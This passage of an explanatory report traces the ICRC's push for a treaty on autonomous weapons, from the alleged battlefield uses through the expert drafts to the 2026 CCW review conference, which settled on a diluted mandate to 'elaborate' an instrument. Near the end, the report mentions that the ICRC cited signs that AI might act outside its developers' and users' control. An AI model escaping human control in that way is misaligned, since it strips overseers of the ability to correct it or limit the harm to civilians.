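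The ICRC wants states to act early, as they did with blinding lasers, so that no one has to give anything up. But the precedent is weaker than it seems, because armies could do without blinding lasers and kept other military lasers, whereas many now consider autonomous drones essential. The precedent fits the proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons better than the proposed restrictions on other autonomous weapons, since, according to the ICRC, armies currently use autonomous weapons other than mines against objects rather than people.

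Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that willing states should go ahead without the others. The mine ban suggests that this could reduce harm and put pressure on manufacturers, but also that members may leave when they feel threatened by a neighbour that never joined.

### Are armies already using these weapons?

Spoljaric opened with "allegations" that autonomous weapons were in use. Under the ICRC's broad definition, their use is certain. The United States has operated ship and air defences with autonomous modes for decades. Israeli tanks in Gaza carry Trophy, a system that detects and intercepts incoming rockets. In Ukraine, investigators have found Russian POM-3 mines, which sense approaching footsteps and so target people. Ukraine has fired artillery shells that release munitions which search for armoured vehicles on their way down. Spoljaric presumably meant newer, mobile weapons that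 use AI to find their own targets, and the evidence that those are in use is much weaker.

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not show that they had chosen targets or killed anyone in that mode. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack.

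Many drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine use software to stay on a target after jamming cuts the operator's link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition if the operator chose the target. But a Ukrainian developer said in 2023 that its Saker Scout drone had carried out a few strikes without human oversight, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Both sources may be biased, since the developer sells its drone and Ukraine is fighting Russia.

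The best-known allegations from Gaza concern software that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a program called Lavender had marked thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes approved a strike after about 20 seconds. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify militants. Even if the report is right, people approved the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, though it may be just as dangerous to civilians.

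It is difficult to verify that a drone attacked without an operator's approval, because many drones can work with or without it and the wreckage looks the same either way. Investigators would usually need the weapon's logs or a witness from the unit that used it. It is easier to establish what a weapon can do. According to the United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair said in 2026 that the group's working description of autonomous weapons depended on what a system is capable of. By that test, the V2U would count as an autonomous weapon if the Ukrainian account of it is correct, whether or not it had ever attacked without an operator.

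By June 2026 the ICRC was calling autonomous weapons "already a reality", without naming a weapon or an incident. This is true of the broad category, but Spoljaric's more cautious wording from 2024 still better describes the public evidence on AI weapons that find and kill people by themselves.

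## What became of the call for a treaty by 2026?

States did not conclude a treaty by 2026 or formally begin negotiating one. After the Vienna conference, more and more governments said they were ready to negotiate, but the draft they would have started from ended up with little of what Spoljaric had asked for. Nobody has shown that her speech influenced either trend, and Austria, Guterres and campaigners were pressing for much the same things.

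### 2024 and 2025: growing support and a provisional draft

Austria ended the Vienna conference on 30 April 2024 with a Chair's Summary, where it affirmed a strong commitment to work urgently for an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons. Delegates had not negotiated the wording, so the summary did not commit any other government.

Guterres's report to the General Assembly, dated 1 July, came next. WFUNA (2025), the World Federation of United Nations Associations, reprinted it for a student simulation of the UN. Guterres's own account fills fewer than 20 of the 179 pages, and the rest reproduces views that governments and others had sent him. He again called for a treaty by 2026, but he wanted to ban weapons that both function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Spoljaric's proposed ban would cover a weapon that targets people while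 a supervisor watches, but his might not.

On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. The consultations were for discussion only, and the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva continued to do the drafting.

In 2023 the CCW parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair called this a carefully crafted formula in a briefing for the New York consultations (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted voluntary guidelines to work on the same text without either side giving way.

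The chair revised the draft, called a "rolling text", as talks went on. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that no part has reached consensus until the whole text has. A state could therefore reopen any provisionally agreed paragraph until the last day.

The number of states willing to negotiate grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number passed 70 during the group's March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128. In autumn 2025, 156 states also backed a General Assembly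 resolution that asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Because the CCW decides by consensus, majority support was not enough to start negotiations there.

### What the experts did with Spoljaric's demands

On 25 August 2026, a week before the experts' final session, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing a moral red line, which they described as machines autonomously targeting humans. That description is closer to what Spoljaric said in Vienna than to the broader wording of their 2023 appeal. They said their concerns were the same as in 2023 but the risks "have intensified" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). They called the CCW's review conference in November the "clearest path available" to negotiations.

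By then the experts' draft contained no ban on weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC reviewed the July version and asked for two additions.

One was the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, worded almost as the ICRC had proposed in 2024. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL. It also warned that police forces might adopt them outside war, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Criminals or terrorists might also obtain them, it said.

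The other was the limit to military objectives by nature, which was in the drafts of May and December 2025 but had disappeared by July 2026. The ICRC warned that without such additions, the text would merely restate IHL.

The July draft came closer to meeting the demand on unpredictable weapons. One paragraph prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its user could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Another required the weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Reaching Critical Will, participants at talks in January 2026 had complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from an earlier draft. But the paragraph on effects covered only use, whereas the ICRC also wanted to ban development, production and transfer. The ICRC described that paragraph as implementing the existing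 prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so it would have added little to the law.

The ICRC nevertheless called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027, which in practice meant giving up on finishing a treaty by 2026.

The experts' chair later told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, welcomed the report as an important step by 128 states. Løvold described the report as "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia.

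The ICRC's next working paper, written for the November conference, supports the description but not necessarily the blame. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarises the paper in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*. According to the ICRC, the experts failed to agree on what any prohibitions or restrictions should contain and only confirmed general principles of IHL. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text.

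| Demand | Draft of July 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Absent | Absent |
| Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons | Ban on use if the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects | No ban |
| Attack only military objectives by nature | Removed | "Appropriate" limits on types of target |
| Limit area, time and scale, and keep a human in control | Specific measures on human judgement and control | "Appropriate" limits on area, duration and scale, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible |

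As the last row shows, some of the ICRC's restrictions remained. The report also recommends guarding against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much, and it affirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But because the limits need only be "appropriate", each army can decide how large an area or how long a search is acceptable. In the earlier example, a commander could still send an autonomous weapon after the requisitioned bus if the chosen limits seemed appropriate, whereas the ICRC's limit on targets would have prohibited this.

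### The vote in New York

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW parties to begin negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reported 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

The 2023 resolution, which asked for little more than a report, won 164 votes in the same committee. Three years later, almost as many states supported a call to negotiate. Over the same period, the United States moved from supporting such resolutions to opposing them. India voted against the 2023 resolution but did not vote against the later one.

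### Rival plans for the review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The conference had several plans to consider for the expert group's next mandate.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding instrument, which states could revise as technology and military practice changed and could apply at once, without waiting for ratification. The United States also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. On 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. They said states should settle the remaining disagreements in those negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. A third plan, set out in a conference document, allowed two years for the protocol.

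| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference document | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

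Løvold reports that a clear majority backed the two-year plan early in the week, and that about a dozen states also supported the one-year deadline. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, according to Løvold, and the final document records that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Much of the bargaining over the mandate then took place behind closed doors. The most detailed public account is Løvold's, whose newsletter is published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. In his telling, the text changed as follows:

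1. **Early in the week**, the proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. **By Thursday evening**, square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, surrounded all its operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. **On Friday afternoon**, a new version called for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework agreement.
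4. **On Friday night**, this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then a similar instrument without that presumption.
5. **At about 2:00 on Saturday**, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. **By 3:30**, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

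Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold's account opens with Russia's refusal of the word "negotiate", but his chronology suggests that supporters of a treaty had already made the more important concession. Before 2:00, they had dropped the commitment to a protocol to try to win over both Russia and the United States. Even if Russia had accepted the 2:00 text, states would have been negotiating an instrument that might still have been voluntary.

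The American position is easier to document than Russia's because it appears in the working paper and the October vote. The evidence for Russia's role in the final hours is mainly informal accounts from the talks, and the conference's final document does not name the states that objected. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia above all.

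### What states agreed to do

The decision requires the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus, without deciding its nature in advance. The instrument should set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and report to the CCW parties in 2028.

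This goes further than the 2023 mandate, since the group must now write the instrument and not only its elements. The decision does not commit states to a treaty, though drafting a text together and agreeing on it by consensus is arguably negotiating, whatever they call it. Any state can block a treaty when the group makes its recommendation and again when the parties consider it. Even a protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and the one on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, more than thirty years after its adoption.

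Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively, given Guterres's hopes for a binding deal in 2026. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the talks, welcomed "a significant step forward". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had wanted a protocol within a year, was less pleased, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

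Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots condemned a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, accused states of putting off the decision for two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states were content to keep talking for a 14th year while the weapons "enable atrocities".

Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules must now look outside the CCW. The campaign group Article 36 (2024) had recommended this two years earlier and pointed to the General Assembly, where a few states could not block progress. The October vote suggests that many states would support such a process. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they have with the mine ban treaty.

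### The ICRC after Geneva

Spoljaric had made a last appeal on 12 November, published as the ICRC's *States must act to ensure the future of warfare* (2026). In its response to the outcome, first posted on 20 November and updated the next day, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but called the overwhelming majority that had spoken in favour of negotiations a strong signal.

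The ICRC's demands had not changed since Vienna. According to 日本時事新聞, the organization now also cited signs that AI might act outside the control of its developers and users. This concern differs from Spoljaric's 2024 warning about opaque algorithms.

On 24 November, Spoljaric addressed a UN Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. The title of her published statement, the ICRC's *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), sets out a broader principle than her Vienna speech did, that none of these should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control. Guterres told the same debate that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). He again called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty (Deeb, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*,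 2026).

On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a plea to "revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
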